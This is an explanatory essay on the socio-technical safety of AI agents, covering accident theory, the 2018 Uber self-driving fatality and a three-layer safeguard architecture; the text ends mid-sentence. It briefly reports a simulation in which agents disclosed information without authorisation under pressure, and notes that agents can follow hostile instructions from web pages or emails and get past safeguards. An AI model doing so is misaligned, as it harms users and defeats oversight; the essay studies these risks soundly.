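# Socio-technical approaches to AI agent safety: technical design, organisational governance and local context

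## What it means to call the safety of an AI agent socio-technical

An AI agent is a system in which a language model, or other AI, plans steps towards a goal and carries them out through tools, software or machinery. A socio-technical system consists of people, organisations, rules and technology that together produce outcomes none of them produces alone. To call an agent's safety socio-technical is to claim that it is one of these outcomes and so depends on more than the model.

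In the socio-technical view, the safety of an AI agent depends on three factors. Technical robustness is how reliably the model, its tools, its permissions and its software safeguards behave, including under unusual conditions. Organisational governance covers who may approve, watch, change, stop and retire an agent, and whether those people have the time, skill and authority to do it. Environmental context includes the electricity, connectivity, languages, institutions, law and other agents where the agent runs. Engineers and social scientists developed the underlying idea in work on coal mines, nuclear plants and aircraft long before anyone applied it to AI.

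### From answering to acting

A language model on its own turns text into text. An agent connects the model to an action layer, which is software that passes the model's output to a browser, a database, a command line or a motor and returns the result. This matches the classic definition of an agent, which *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (2025) repeats, as something that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. In a software agent, the actuator is an action module, which turns the model's decisions into effects.

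Donta, Saleh and colleagues (2026), in *Socio-technical aspects of Agentic AI*, describe an agentic system as a loop. A perception module turns raw input into structured data, a cognition module interprets it, a planning module breaks the goal into ordered steps, and an execution module issues the commands. The result of each command goes back to planning, and a memory stores what happened for later use. If a robotic arm meets an unexpected obstacle, for example, the execution module has to reconcile the failed movement with the goal and may request a new plan. A mistake in the plan affects the world only when it is executed. Donta and colleagues therefore treat execution as the place where safety, human oversight and responsibility become practical matters.

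Someone who asks a chatbot for code reads it, or at least decides whether to run it, and so acts as a safeguard, even if nobody planned it that way. An agent runs the code itself. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), the interim report of 75 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, gives the main purpose of agents as reducing the need for human involvement, which makes the work faster and cheaper. Reducing human involvement also removes the unplanned safeguard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) likewise says that when a system acts autonomously, people find it harder to step in before a failure does harm.

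An agent that takes actions raises questions that hardly arise when a model only shows an answer on a screen: who gave the agent its permissions, whether anyone sees an action before it takes effect, whether anyone can undo it afterwards, and what else the same account can reach. Studying the model can settle very little of this.

### Coal mines, reactors and slices of cheese

In 1951 Eric Trist and Ken Bamforth, of the Tavistock Institute in London, published a study of British coal mines that had recently mechanised. Under the older methods, a small group of miners did the whole job on a short stretch of the coalface. Conveyors and cutting machines let managers open a much longer face and split the work over three shifts, each with its own narrow tasks. Each shift depended on the previous one having finished, and no group was responsible for the full cycle. Output was disappointing, and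 absence and tension rose. Tavistock researchers later found pits where miners with similar machinery had formed self-managing groups that shared out the tasks, and these groups did better. The researchers concluded that machinery and the organisation of work have to be designed together. Their evidence concerned output and morale more than accidents, so it supports the general idea of a socio-technical system more than it supports conclusions about safety.

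The sociologist Charles Perrow applied the idea to accidents in *Normal Accidents* (1984), prompted by the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. In an interactively complex system, parts affect one another in ways that neither designers nor operators foresee. In a tightly coupled system, there is so little slack that trouble spreads before anyone can intervene. Perrow argued that serious accidents are "normal" in a system with both properties, meaning that they are rare but result from its structure. Extra safety devices do not necessarily help, since each one adds more connections.

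In the 1990s, the psychologist James Reason offered a more hopeful picture, comparing an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, and harm gets through only when the holes line up. Some holes are active failures, such as an operator's slip. Others are latent conditions, such as understaffing or a poor design decision made years earlier. The practice of layering safeguards, so that one can catch what another misses, comes from this picture. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, object that the cheese model treats failure as random. This is somewhat unfair to Reason, whose latent conditions are not random. It is a fair criticism of a looser version that counts the slices but ignores common-cause failure, in which one condition disables several safeguards at once, so that the layers protect less than their number suggests.

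In 1997 the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen proposed an explanation of where latent conditions come from. He described a society's control of risk as a stack of levels: government, regulators, company, management, staff, and the hazardous work at the bottom. Laws, rules and plans travel down the stack, and information about how the work actually goes should travel up. Meanwhile, cost pressure and workload push people at every level to save money and effort. Each small saving makes sense to the person who makes it, but nobody sees how close all the savings together have brought the work to an accident.

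In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described this stack in terms of control theory. Her basic unit is the control loop, which consists of a controller, the actions it can take, the process it acts on and the feedback it receives. A pilot and an aircraft form such a loop, and so do a regulator and an airline. Leveson defines an accident as a loss of control somewhere in the stack. A controller may take an unsafe action or omit a necessary one, act at the wrong time, or stop too soon or too late. Often the cause is that the controller's picture of the process no longer matches the process. Leveson adds that delay matters too, because standards can take years to change and so may lag behind the technology. Accidents can therefore happen without any part breaking. She calls safety an emergent property, meaning that it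 belongs to the whole system and nobody can determine it by examining the parts one by one.

### A reliable part in an unsafe system

Bengio and colleagues define an AI system as reliable if it consistently performs its intended function under the conditions it was designed for. A system is safe if it is unlikely to cause harm, so it can have either property without the other.

Kroll and colleagues describe a machine learning model that helped American health providers decide which high-risk patients should receive care. Its developers used what each patient's healthcare had cost as a measure of how ill the patient was. Because of structural inequalities in the United States, Black patients spend far less on healthcare than others with equivalent conditions, so a model that predicts costs correctly will score a Black patient as healthier than an equally sick white patient. The model may be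 an excellent predictor of cost, but making it more accurate would only reproduce the gap more faithfully. Testing the model against its own specification would not have revealed the bias, which the developers missed despite worrying about bias, because it came from their choice to use cost as a measure of need.

The first of Dobbe's seven lessons for AI in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) is Leveson's statement that "high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety."

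### How the idea reached AI

The 2022 chapter by Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology is one of the main ways Leveson's work entered the debate on AI. Dobbe defines a socio-technical AI system as technical artefacts, human agents and institutions together, and adopts four conditions that any controller must meet. It must have a goal that includes the safety limits it must enforce, the ability to affect the process it controls, the ability to observe that process, and an adequate model of it.

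Dobbe applies the conditions to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, relying partly on a risk classification system. The system used illegitimate inputs and did not represent what an accusation does to a household, and there were no safeguards to stop wrong accusations. Many families fell into debt and lost their homes. Dobbe includes proper legal means for a family to contest the verdict among the missing controls, which no improvement to the classifier would have provided. The analysis sorts the failures convincingly, but sorting them after a disaster is easier than finding them beforehand.

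A year later, *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, applied the same tradition to testing. It proposed evaluation at the levels of capability, human interaction and systemic impact. For misinformation, a capability test measures how often a model produces false statements. A study of human interaction tests whether people believe them, which depends on who is reading and how clearly the product labels its output. A study of systemic impact examines effects on public knowledge and trust, which depend partly on whether a society has fact-checking institutions. Weidinger and colleagues also collected the safety evaluations of generative AI that they knew of up to October 2023. Most were at the capability level, and three quarters covered only text output.

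Their levels are similar to the three factors but not the same. Systemic impact largely concerns how AI affects its surroundings, whereas environmental context concerns how the surroundings affect the agent's safety. The survey is also dated, and it covered systems that generate content and barely considered agents.

The best-known official assessment of AI risk was narrower at first, and its critics have not always reported why. The Bengio interim report of May 2024 leaves political, legal and social measures out of its chapter on reducing risk, but calls them "equally important" and closely intertwined with technical measures. It also lists competition between developers and slow regulation among the factors that raise risk. The report gives no direct reason for omitting nontechnical measures. The closest is a remark in the introduction that the experts do not comment on policy options,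 because policymakers must choose how to balance the opportunities and the risks. The experts mention a shortage of time, but only to explain why they covered general-purpose AI and left out narrow systems. The omission limits the chapter's scope and does not imply that technical methods would be enough.

The full report followed in January 2025, and Dobbe (2025) replied within a week or so in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*. Dobbe objects mainly to the report's definitions. The report defined a system as one or more models with other components such as interfaces and filters, which leaves out the user. It defined safety as the avoidance of harmful outputs, which Dobbe considers reliability rather than safety. Dobbe's counterexample is weather prediction in aviation, where people and procedures make up for an unreliable component. Forecasts are sometimes wrong, but flying is still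 safe because crews receive fresh measurements and train for sudden changes. Kroll and colleagues, by contrast, call good performance at the component level necessary for responsible design. The two positions are compatible if a component is allowed to be unreliable only where something else will catch its mistakes in time.

Dobbe also argues that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron, because nobody can fully state what such a flexible system should and should not do, and recommends simpler models for many safety-critical uses. The recommendation may be sound, but the broader claim is in tension with the weather example. If safety is a property of the system in use, a general-purpose model might be safe in one use and unsafe in another.

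By 2026 the official assessment had moved partway towards a socio-technical view. Bengio and colleagues define safety by the likelihood of harm, whether from misuse or malfunction, and cover institutional challenges and the resilience of society. But they still define an AI system as a model combined with components such as a chat interface, which excludes the user. Work on agents has gone further. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) defines the system around an agent inside an AI company to include the developers who prompt it, the pipelines that gate its output, the monitoring, and the company policies that configure them all. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) divides responsibility among developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source communities, on the grounds that no single actor can ensure that an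 agent is reliable, secure and trustworthy.

Donta and colleagues offer the most systematic statement of this view for agents. They match each module of the agent's loop to the outside conditions that affect it: privacy and consent for perception, interpretability for cognition, organisational and legal limits for planning, and oversight and traceability for execution. They found that earlier surveys had treated governance separately from design. Their conceptual map, based on the literature, helps a designer see which conditions to consider for each module, but it does not measure how much any of them matters.

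### Three ways for three factors to combine

Saying that technology, organisation and surroundings all matter leaves open how they combine. A compact way to put the argument is

S = f(T, O, E)

where S is the safety of an agent in use, T its technical robustness, O the organisational governance over it and E the environmental context. This is shorthand and not a measured law. There is no agreed unit for any of the four letters, and nobody has estimated the function f. Researchers who think that a capable model's own goals matter most could accept the formula and put nearly all the weight on T. Its use is to force a choice about f, and there are at least three candidates.

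Under the additive reading, safety is a weighted sum of the three factors, S = aT + bO + cE, with fixed weights a, b and c. A given improvement in the model then adds the same amount of safety everywhere, and strength in one factor makes up for weakness in another. Under the weakest-link reading, safety equals the lowest factor, S = min(T, O, E), so money spent on the other two is wasted until someone improves that factor. Under the interaction reading, the effect of each factor depends on the level of the others, as in the simple product S = T × O × E.

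A hypothetical example shows how much the advice differs. Each factor is scored from 0 to 1, and the agent has a good model (T = 0.9), decent governance (O = 0.8) and poor surroundings (E = 0.3). In the additive case, the three factors have equal weights.

| | Additive | Weakest link | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Raise T by 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Raise E by 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.29 |

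If safety is the sum of the model's quality and the quality of its surroundings, a planner has no reason to prefer improving one over the other. If safety depends only on the weaker of the two, here the surroundings, the planner would spend everything on them. If safety is the two multiplied together, the planner would still start with the surroundings, but a better model would also help.

The readings are harder to tell apart than the table suggests, for two reasons. First, whether factors "add up" depends on the scale, because taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, log S = log T + log O + log E. The additive reading is therefore a definite claim only once someone says what S measures, such as serious incidents per thousand tasks. Second, the weakest-link rule is strictly a special case of interaction, because under it the value of a better model depends on the other two factors.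 Simply saying that "it all interacts" is therefore hard to refute, but the claim becomes informative when someone says which factor changes the effect of which, and in what direction.

A technical improvement can even cause more harm, which none of the three simple formulas allows. Dobbe gives the example of facial recognition used to persecute a group, where greater accuracy is worse for the targets. The Boeing 737 MAX-8 is a less clear example. According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing told regulators that a subsystem's good record on a military tanker, the KC-46, was enough evidence for its use in the 737 MAX-8. The subsystem differed in important ways on the new aircraft, pilots were not told, and a series of fatal accidents followed. The evidence of safety did not carry over. But because both the subsystem and the setting had changed, the case does not isolate the effect of the setting.

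Separating the readings properly would require varying the factors independently while holding the task fixed. *Workerville* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026) did something close to this in simulation. The study gave agents built on six leading models 210 office-type tasks, each with a built-in hazard, and changed only three conditions around the agent. A simulated supervisor could urge caution or press for action before approval. Peer agents could warn against shortcuts or treat them as normal. The agent's stored memory could record good experiences with careful work, or resentment and precedents for acting first. The study ran every task under 16 combinations of these conditions.

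Agents disclosed information without authorisation in 16.5% of cases when there were no adverse conditions, 60.1% when there were two, and 50.3% when there were all three. The drop of about ten percentage points suggests that harms do not simply add up, since a third source of pressure should then have raised the rate further. Nor does the worst condition seem to set the limit, since adding the third could then have raised the rate or left it unchanged, but not lowered it. Possibly an agent under pressure from every side is more likely to treat the situation as suspicious, though the rates alone cannot establish that.

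Luo and colleagues showed that pressures on an agent can combine in ways that adding up their separate effects would not predict. This gives only limited support to the view that T, O and E interact, because the supervisors and peers were simulated and the study did not vary the quality of the safeguards, a real organisation's staffing, or the power supply and law of any place. Whether T, O and E interact in actual deployments remains an open question, and it is hard to answer because nobody can change one factor at a time there.

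## The fatal crash of Uber's self-driving test car in 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with an autonomous vehicle. The car was a Volvo XC90 to which a division of the ride-hailing company Uber had added its own sensors and driving software. An Uber employee sat at the wheel to take over if the software failed. The car predates language-model agents, but it was an AI agent because its software planned and carried out the driving.

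The case is old by the standards of AI, but its public record is unusually complete. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), covers the software, the operator, the company, the state and the federal regulator. The NTSB is an independent agency that investigates accidents without assigning blame.

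### From detection to impact

Uber's software detected objects using radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and classified each one as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its recent positions and from a goal typical of its class, such as following a lane. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the recent positions. It assigned no goal to "other" objects, so it predicted they would stay where they were. It also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, and could predict that such a person would cross the road only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. The NTSB's timeline shows that the software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian.

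| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No path; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and other by turns | Stationary and next lane by turns |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
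| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Delay ends; alarm sounds |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Operator takes the wheel |

The car slowed a little in the last seconds only because it was due to turn right at the next junction.

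Uber's engineers built in the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. When avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, the software delayed braking for one second. This gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking hard to reduce the impact.

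The limit on braking mattered as well as the delay. When the delay began, the car was travelling at about 19 metres per second and was roughly 22 metres from the point of impact. Stopping distance is v²/2a, where v is speed and a is deceleration, which gives about 27 metres at the software's own limit and about 21 metres at the 0.92 g that Tempe police calculated for this car on this road. Even without the delay, the software could not have stopped the car in time within its own limit, though the car could have hit Herzberg at a much lower speed. The larger failure came earlier, in the four seconds when the software was tracking her without predicting where she was going.

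Volvo had fitted the car with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Uber's design switched both off whenever Uber's software was driving. The companies said this was because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk across the road. Its emergency braking prevented the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and the real car was going slightly faster than 43 mph, the top speed for Volvo's pedestrian braking. But in a British track test of the same model at the crash speed, the car either missed the dummy or slowed considerably.

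### The operator, the company and the state

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She was looking down towards it for 34% of the time that the car was moving on public roads, and looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. Her last glance down lasted from six seconds to about one second before impact. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react, which would probably have been enough.

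Uber banned phones at the wheel and had a camera facing the operator in every test car, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. In the eleven months to February 2018 the company caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, usually after someone had reported them. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed recordings of the operator in the crash, and Uber had rewarded her for good performance a few months earlier.

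Until the autumn of 2017, each car had carried two people, one to watch the road and one to take notes on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person with a tablet, which allowed it to run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department, no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations, who had no background in safety management, also served as safety manager. Uber's trainers used motorised dummies to prepare operators for people crossing outside a crosswalk, but its engineers had given the software no way to assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing there.

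Arizona required almost nothing of companies that tested self-driving cars with a person inside. An order the governor signed 17 days before the crash required a written statement from companies that tested empty cars, but Uber filed none because its cars always had someone inside. California required a permit, operator training and crash reports. According to a University of York course on FutureLearn, Arizona's governor had announced in 2016 that "Arizona welcomes Uber self-driving cars with open arms and wide open roads." Federal safety self-assessments were voluntary, and nobody evaluated the ones companies submitted. Federal standards did not require automatic emergency braking, so Uber did not break any by switching off Volvo's system.

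The street's design also contributed. The median had a brick pattern that looked like a footpath, although signs directed pedestrians to the crosswalk 380 feet away. The city replaced the bricks with rocks after the crash. The NTSB also listed Herzberg's decision to cross there as a contributing factor, and said methamphetamine may have affected her judgement.

Better software, Volvo's braking or an attentive operator would each probably have saved the pedestrian. At least for a single accident, this counts against the weakest-link reading of the socio-technical argument, because one strong safeguard would have made up for the weak ones. The simplest explanation is then bad luck. Robohub's *Almost every thing that went wrong in the Uber fatality* treats such a crash as a mistake by the car that coincides with a lapse by the driver, and argues that testing is acceptable if this rarely happens.

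The safeguards depended on each other, which that explanation misses. Uber could suppress braking and leave Volvo's system off because it counted on the operator to intervene, and it then removed the second person who might have noticed that the operator was not watching. One person's attention therefore mattered more as the car's own defences were weakened. Technical robustness and organisational governance clearly interacted here, and most of the evidence comes from the company's own design.

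### Macrae's five sources of risk

The safety researcher Carl Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, used the crash to build a general framework. He collected 48 documents: 18 from the NTSB investigation, seven from Uber and 23 press reports. He labelled every detail that seemed relevant, merged the labels into broader concepts, and compared these with existing theories of accidents. He identified 24 patterns of failure and grouped them under five headings, whose initials form the framework's name, SOTEC.

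| Source of risk | Where it arises | Example from the crash | Nearest of the three factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Dependence between parts of the system | A changed classification prevented a prediction, which prevented early braking | None; it concerns how the factors connect |
| Organisational | Supervision, roles and rules | One operator, no safety manager, little state oversight | Organisational governance, except the state's role |
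| Technological | Abilities and limits of the machine | Uber's software replaced Volvo's braking without matching it | Technical robustness |
| Epistemic | What people know or fail to learn | Operators often met jaywalkers, but the software was not ready for them | Mostly organisational governance |
| Cultural | Shared values and assumptions | Managers assumed that one person would stay alert with little checking | Mostly organisational governance |

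SOTEC therefore divides organisational governance finely but has no separate category for environmental context, and none of the 24 patterns concerns the layout of the street. Macrae classes missing regulation under organisational risk and competition under cultural risk. For competition, he cites a former chief executive's remark that Uber would be "no longer a thing" if it fell behind in self-driving cars.

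According to Macrae, Uber chose Arizona partly because its rules were light, after California had revoked the company's licences. Uber therefore partly chose its own environment. A study that treated organisation and environment, two of the three factors, as independent would miss the possibility that weak organisations seek out weakly regulated environments.

Macrae also suggests how the five sources reinforced one another. In this account, pressure to log more miles encouraged the switch to one operator, and concern for passengers' comfort encouraged the limits on braking. These links are plausible but rest on press reports. Uber told the NTSB that it delayed braking because of false alarms, though concern for comfort could also have played a part.

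### The problem of hindsight

In 2009 the safety researchers Jonas Lundberg, Carl Rollenhagen and Erik Hollnagel warned that "what you look for is what you find". They meant that investigators tend to find the causes that fit their model of accidents. Readers of the Tempe evidence have drawn different conclusions from much the same facts. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's management as a contributing factor. A critic on the human-factors website Visual Expert calls this "highly surprising", because the NTSB itself accepted that people are bad at monitoring automation. Macrae says that he coded the documents with socio-technical theories in mind, so his finding of socio-technical causes is weak evidence that such causes matter most.

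The NTSB's explanation of the operator's behaviour may show the same tendency. It attributed her distraction to automation complacency, in which people stop watching a machine because it rarely fails. It had already found overreliance on automation in two Tesla crashes. But according to press reports that Macrae cites, Uber's cars were not that reliable in the weeks before the crash, and people had to take over every one to three miles. Complacency is still possible, because this car had run for 19 minutes without trouble and the operator had completed the route 73 times, but she may also simply have decided to watch television.

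SOTEC's flexibility is also a problem. Macrae uses the one-second delay to illustrate structural, organisational and technological patterns, and the loss of the second operator to illustrate organisational, epistemic and cultural ones. A fact that fits under three headings cannot show that the headings name separate causes. Macrae also does not report how many of the 24 patterns were present at companies that had no fatal crashes. He calls the framework provisional, and suggests that it might also help to explain the stock market "flash crash" of 2010 and a flawed model for pneumonia patients. These examples show that SOTEC is easy to apply, but that would also be true of a framework that could explain anything.

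The best reply is to use the framework before the outcome is known. *Applying the “SOTEC” framework of sociotechnical risk analysis* does this for a swarm of robots meant to run a public cloakroom, looking for risks and regulations that might address them. This would test the framework properly if someone recorded the predicted failures and later compared them with what went wrong, including anything the analysis had missed.

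Comparing cases could also help. Macrae (2024), in *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems*, applied SOTEC to healthcare through interviews with developers, clinicians, managers and regulators. Interviews show what informed people worry about, which may differ from what causes harm. Engineering X's *Safer Complex Systems* covers the Tempe crash alongside other failures such as the Challenger disaster and the Hatfield rail crash. But a collection of accidents leaves out organisations that had the same weaknesses without having an accident. Comparing collisions and near misses per mile for one-person and two-person crews would be more informative.

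Remedies provide the firmest evidence because they can be tested. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's automatic braking could stay on, which shows that the original conflict could be solved. Uber also removed the one-second delay, kept an object's history when its classification changed, and allowed for jaywalkers. In a simulation of the crash, the new software recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. However, Uber ran the simulation itself, on a crash its engineers had already studied. It reported no increase in false alarms without the delay, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

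Uber also went back to two people per car, installed a camera system that alerts them when the driver looks away, and set up a safety department. No simulation can show whether this department would have prevented the crash. The NTSB knew of no comprehensive study of whether state testing rules improve safety. The case therefore provides strong evidence about the technology and good evidence about the operator, but conclusions about management and regulation rest mostly on informed judgement.

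### What earlier disasters add

In July 2026, Kroll and colleagues identified six conditions that recur across many disasters: poor perception of risk, incentives that favour growth, constant rush, suppression of bad news, the belief that safe components make a safe system, and the habit of pushing responsibility down to operators. They use Uber to illustrate the last, since prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide and she took the blame for a wider failure. The example is less clear-cut than they suggest, because the NTSB thought she could probably have prevented the crash.

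The most useful lesson from Kroll and colleagues is that an organisation can hear a warning and still fail to act on it. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, engineers repeatedly warned against launching in the cold, but they had no power to stop the launch. At Silicon Valley Bank, the risk department's test showed that rising interest rates would endanger the bank. The department responded by changing the model's assumptions, and the bank collapsed about two and a half years later, after rates rose. Kroll and colleagues conclude that an organisation has to agree in advance which warnings will be decisive, or it will argue about each one under pressure.

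Uber had no such agreement. According to press reports cited in Macrae, staff could not halt testing when they thought it unsafe. A few days before the crash, a manager urged colleagues not to "drive the cars more than is necessary."

Kroll and colleagues give site reliability engineering, the discipline that large technology companies use to keep their online services running, as a working example of such an agreement. Its main tool is the error budget. If a company promises that a service will be available 99.9% of the time, the budget allows about 43 minutes of failure in a 30-day month. Once outages have used up the budget, engineers can delay new features until the service is stable again. Managers may overrule them, but this is deliberately made difficult and requires a written review afterwards.

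Error budgets show that software companies can bind themselves in advance, even when their software changes fast. They are less convincing as a model for safety, because they accept a certain amount of failure, whereas safety engineering tries to prevent defined harms altogether. They also work partly because outages cost the company money. The risk to people like Herzberg, who was not Uber's customer, did not show up as lost service. Kroll and colleagues accept that where a company's interests do not favour safety, the pressure has to come from outside, for instance from regulation.

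### How a car differs from a language-model agent

Uber's car could drive itself only on routes that the company had already mapped, and it could do little except steer, accelerate and brake. A language-model agent may take almost any request and use many different tools, so the ways it could cause harm are much harder to list. Nobody was trying to deceive the car, and it could not look for a way around its restrictions. A language-model agent, by contrast, can pick up hostile instructions from a web page or an email, and a capable one may find a way past a safeguard that blocks its goal. Investigators would learn little about either danger from a crash like the one in Tempe.

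It was also dangerous for the car to do nothing for a second at 43 mph, while many software agents can pause with little harm before they send a payment or delete a file. The pause gives someone a chance to check the action. But an agent can take hundreds of steps while a person reads one, so somebody has to decide beforehand which actions must wait for a check.

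## A three-layer software architecture and the arithmetic of layered safeguards

Pausing an agent before it acts helps only if someone can judge then whether the action is safe. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (May 2026), Bensalem, Dong and colleagues argue that no single check can fully make this judgement, because some of the information it needs does not exist until later. Their position paper presents a mathematical argument and no experiments. It takes the model as given and concerns the software safeguards around it.

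### Three checks at three moments

The running example is a robot in a care home. A caregiver tells it to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00, check on the residents, bring water if needed and disturb nobody during rest periods. A language model turns the instruction into a plan. Software can check the plan against the home's rules immediately, but it needs sensor readings to tell whether the corridors and rooms are as the plan assumes. Whether a movement is safe depends on speeds, distances and forces that arise only once the robot is moving.

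Bensalem and colleagues therefore propose three layers:

| Layer | When it decides | What it checks | In the care home |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Before any observation | Intent, rules and ethics | Rejects a route through a bathroom with cameras on |
| Operational | After the sensors have taken readings, and again as conditions change | Whether the surroundings are within certified limits | Blocks Room 15 during a clinical procedure; limits speed in a dim corridor |
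| Functional | Throughout the movement | Collisions and forces | Stops for a resident; limits the force of the arm |

The certified limits are called the operational design domain, a term from driverless cars. Bensalem and colleagues extend it from physical conditions to institutional ones, such as who may authorise what and which areas are closed at which hours. The operational layer therefore represents organisational governance and environmental context as data, and its decisions can only be as reliable as that data. If nobody records the procedure in Room 15, the software may not block the visit.

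Information also travels upwards. If someone has rearranged the furniture in Room 18 and the robot cannot reach the delivery point, the functional layer reports the obstacle so the system can make a new plan.

The paper's main proof concerns designs with fewer than three separately certified stages. Merging the user and operational layers would mean either approving surroundings that no sensor has yet measured or letting an unauthorised plan begin. Merging the operational and functional layers would let the verdict on the surroundings change with every movement, leaving the movement controller without a fixed assumption to rely on. Bensalem and colleagues argue that a single component making all three checks in sequence would still be a three-layer design, but with hidden boundaries that would prevent outsiders from testing it layer by layer.

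The argument about timing is convincing, but the choice of three layers follows partly from how the paper divides safety into properties. An agent that edits a database has no continuous movement to control, and its functional check might be a single test just before a command runs. It may also need to repeat its checks at each step, because each command changes the database before the next one runs. For software agents too, approving a plan at the start cannot guarantee that each later action is safe.

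### Contracts and the combined bound

An assume-guarantee contract pairs an assumption about what a component receives with a guarantee about what it delivers if the assumption holds. In a probabilistic contract, the guarantee holds with a stated probability, because language models and sensors make errors.

The user layer assumes that an authorised person gave the instruction, and guarantees that the plan includes only permitted rooms and breaks no rules. The operational layer assumes that the plan meets those conditions, and guarantees that the robot stays within its certified conditions and speed limit. The functional layer assumes that the robot stays within those limits, and guarantees that it hits nobody, keeps its force within limits and corrects itself or stops if something goes wrong. Engineers can test each layer by a method that suits it, without modelling the whole system at once.

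A run counts as safe only if all three guarantees hold. Let p_U, p_O and p_F be the probabilities that the user, operational and functional guarantees hold. The probability that at least one fails cannot exceed the sum of the three failure probabilities, so

P(safe) ≥ p_U + p_O + p_F − 2

With the paper's illustrative values of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, the layers fail in 5%, 10% and 8% of runs. These failures affect at most 23% of runs, so at least 77% are safe. This bound holds whether or not failures are independent, because it covers the worst case, in which no two layers fail in the same run. It assumes that the three probabilities are right for the place where the robot works.

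The chain rule of probability gives an exact figure:

P(safe) = p_U × p_O|U × p_F|OU

Here p_O|U is the probability that the operational guarantee holds when the user guarantee does, and p_F|OU is the probability that the functional guarantee holds when both of the others do. Bensalem and colleagues suppose that the user layer removes some plans that would have caused trouble later, and set these two probabilities at 0.94 and 0.96. The result is 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 = 0.857, compared with 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.92 = 0.787 without that benefit. Even with the benefit, about one run in seven would break at least one guarantee. The inputs draw loosely on published tests of similar components, and nobody measured them on such a robot.

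Another formula in the paper adds the rates at which pairs of layers fail together and gives a supposed lower bound of 0.830, but the exact value from the same inputs is 0.826. This differs from 0.857 because the chain-rule figures imply that the user and operational layers fail together in 4.3% of runs, while the pairwise calculation assumes 2%.

The chain rule also shows how much a weak layer lowers the probability of a safe run. If failing sensors reduce p_O to 0.75, and p_O|U falls proportionally, to 0.78, that probability drops from 0.857 to 0.714. Raising both other factors to 0.99 brings it back only to 0.77. This resembles the product reading of the socio-technical argument, in which the weakest layer caps overall safety. However, the resemblance comes from defining a safe run as one in which every guarantee holds, so it is not evidence about how technology, organisations and surroundings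 combine.

### What the proposal leaves open

The hardest problem is estimating the probabilities. Standard statistical guarantees assume independent samples, but each step an agent takes depends on earlier ones, and the same instruction can produce different plans. Uncertainty in each layer's estimate also accumulates in the combined figure. If the builder updates the model, someone has to estimate all the probabilities again.

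Contracts also guarantee nothing once an assumption fails. Bensalem and colleagues would like guarantees that weaken in proportion to the violation, so that a slightly unusual plan reduces safety only slightly. That requires a way to measure how much two plans differ in meaning, which does not yet exist for the plans that language models write.

The design covers only one agent. The user layer checks one person's authority but does not certify messages from other agents. Such messages can mislead an agent without containing any openly harmful instruction. The paper suggests adding a layer to trace each instruction back to a verified person. It also acknowledges that successive checks take time, and that a system could get a perfect safety score by blocking everything.

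Layers that use the same language model may fail in the same runs. In the formula, this raises the share of safe runs because the failures are concentrated in fewer runs. But the formula counts a run as one unsafe run whether one layer failed or all of them did, even though the second case may do far more harm.

### When safeguards fail together

The care robot's layers check different things, so each one has to work. Redundant safeguards check the same thing, and harm gets through only if all of them miss it. Suppose a rule filter, an AI monitor and a human reviewer each examine every action an agent proposes, and each misses 10% of the dangerous ones. If their misses are independent, the joint miss rate is

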